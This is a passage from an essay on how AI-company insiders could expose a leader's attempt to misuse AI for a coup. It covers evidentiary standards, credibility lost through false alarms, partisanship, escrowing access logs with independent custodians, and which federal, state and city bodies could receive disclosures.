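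An insider's judgement that the chief executive is dangerous can be enough to start an inquiry, but a court needs evidence of particular acts. The secret order that Snowden leaked gave the American Civil Liberties Union a case it could bring. For a court to act on a suspected coup, an insider would need to disclose similar evidence, such as an access list or a record of who approved a training run.

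### Earlier warnings that came to nothing

Insiders who predict disaster can make it harder for later insiders to be taken seriously. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would rapidly improve itself. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who come in with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon has taken a similar risk by saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, people ignore the last critics because earlier fears had not come true.

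Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is in serious trouble. If insiders are four times as likely to raise an alarm when there is trouble as when there is none, one alarm should raise his estimate to about 31%. If he has learned from false alarms that they are only 1.5 times as likely to do so, the same alarm should raise it to about 14%. Three independent alarms would then raise it to about 27%.

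Several insiders who corroborate one another can therefore restore some of the lost credibility, as Coxon's colleagues did for him. But they worked in the same field, read the same reports and influenced each other, so three of them counted for less than three independent witnesses. An estimate of a 10% risk is also hard to prove wrong, because even if it were right, the predicted harm would not occur nine times in ten.

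Party loyalty also hinders the response to a disclosure. In September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and compared it to "UKRAINE, UKRAINE, UKRAINE" and his impeachments. The Ukraine affair began with a complaint that an inspector general had found credible and urgent, so even a well-founded report can become a partisan symbol. The reaction to Coxon did not divide entirely by party. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk", and Bernie Sanders, on the Senate's left, also wanted Congress to act. Evidence of a plot by a particular president or a donor to one party would probably divide the parties much more.

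### When a leader can ignore exposure

A leader who already controls the police, the army or the systems that officials rely on may not care what an insider publishes. Even without that control, he might be able to deny everything and carry on if verification takes six weeks and he needs only four more to finish. Insiders can deter him only to the extent that he expects outsiders to act in time.

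One remedy is to deposit evidence with independent parties before anyone suspects misuse. A project could send access logs, approvals and model fingerprints every week to three custodians, such as a court, an evaluator and a state government. Any two of them could open the records if an insider raised an alarm. If each custodian had an independent 80% chance of staying honest and free to act, the chance that at least two would do so would be about 90%. Requiring two would also stop one careless custodian from reading everything. Because nobody in the project could alter the deposited copies, experts could verify an accusation much faster.

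The deposited records would reveal only what the project had recorded, and a leader might run his plan on computers that keep no logs. A classified project could not legally send its papers to most custodians. Even the best records would not help if the leader had already taken over the institutions that would act on them, so someone has to raise the alarm while the project still depends on people who can refuse him.

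### When the authorities are the wrongdoers

If the president is misusing the AI, an official who reports it through the usual channels may be telling the people who ordered it. Even a recipient outside the plot might be afraid to act, or might owe his position to the plotters. The official then needs to reach someone with power whom the president cannot dismiss.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 illustrates the danger of relying on one recipient of disclosures. Wiblin explains that the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary personally took the case to a single court in Washington, and that each order would expire after 45 days. He understands why Anthropic, which has fought with the Trump administration, did not want to give the president more discretion. But he worries most about putting AI companies under the same control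 as the armed forces and intelligence services, and suggests letting state attorneys general go to the court as well.

That would help if the secretary refused to act, though the outcome would still depend on one court. Even a loyal secretary could be a poor choice for an insider to turn to. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry may find nothing, but an insider might understandably want the option of going to another official.

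States and cities can provide a forum for disclosures. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon appeared before the council on 5 October, with Kokotajlo and another former researcher testifying remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and the speaker said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it. One of her bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay.

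However, a city council cannot read classified files or stop a training run in another state, and the federal government can weaken its rivals. The White House helped to stop the Utah bill even though its author was a Republican, as Broadband Breakfast notes.

From January 2027 the Democratic majorities in Congress will be able to investigate a Republican president without his consent. Their committees can issue subpoenas, hold hearings and protect a witness through publicity. But if he vetoed a bill to restrain the project and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Democrats also have an interest in finding him guilty, so an insider who went to them would be wise to give the same evidence to a court or to a Republican who had criticised the project.
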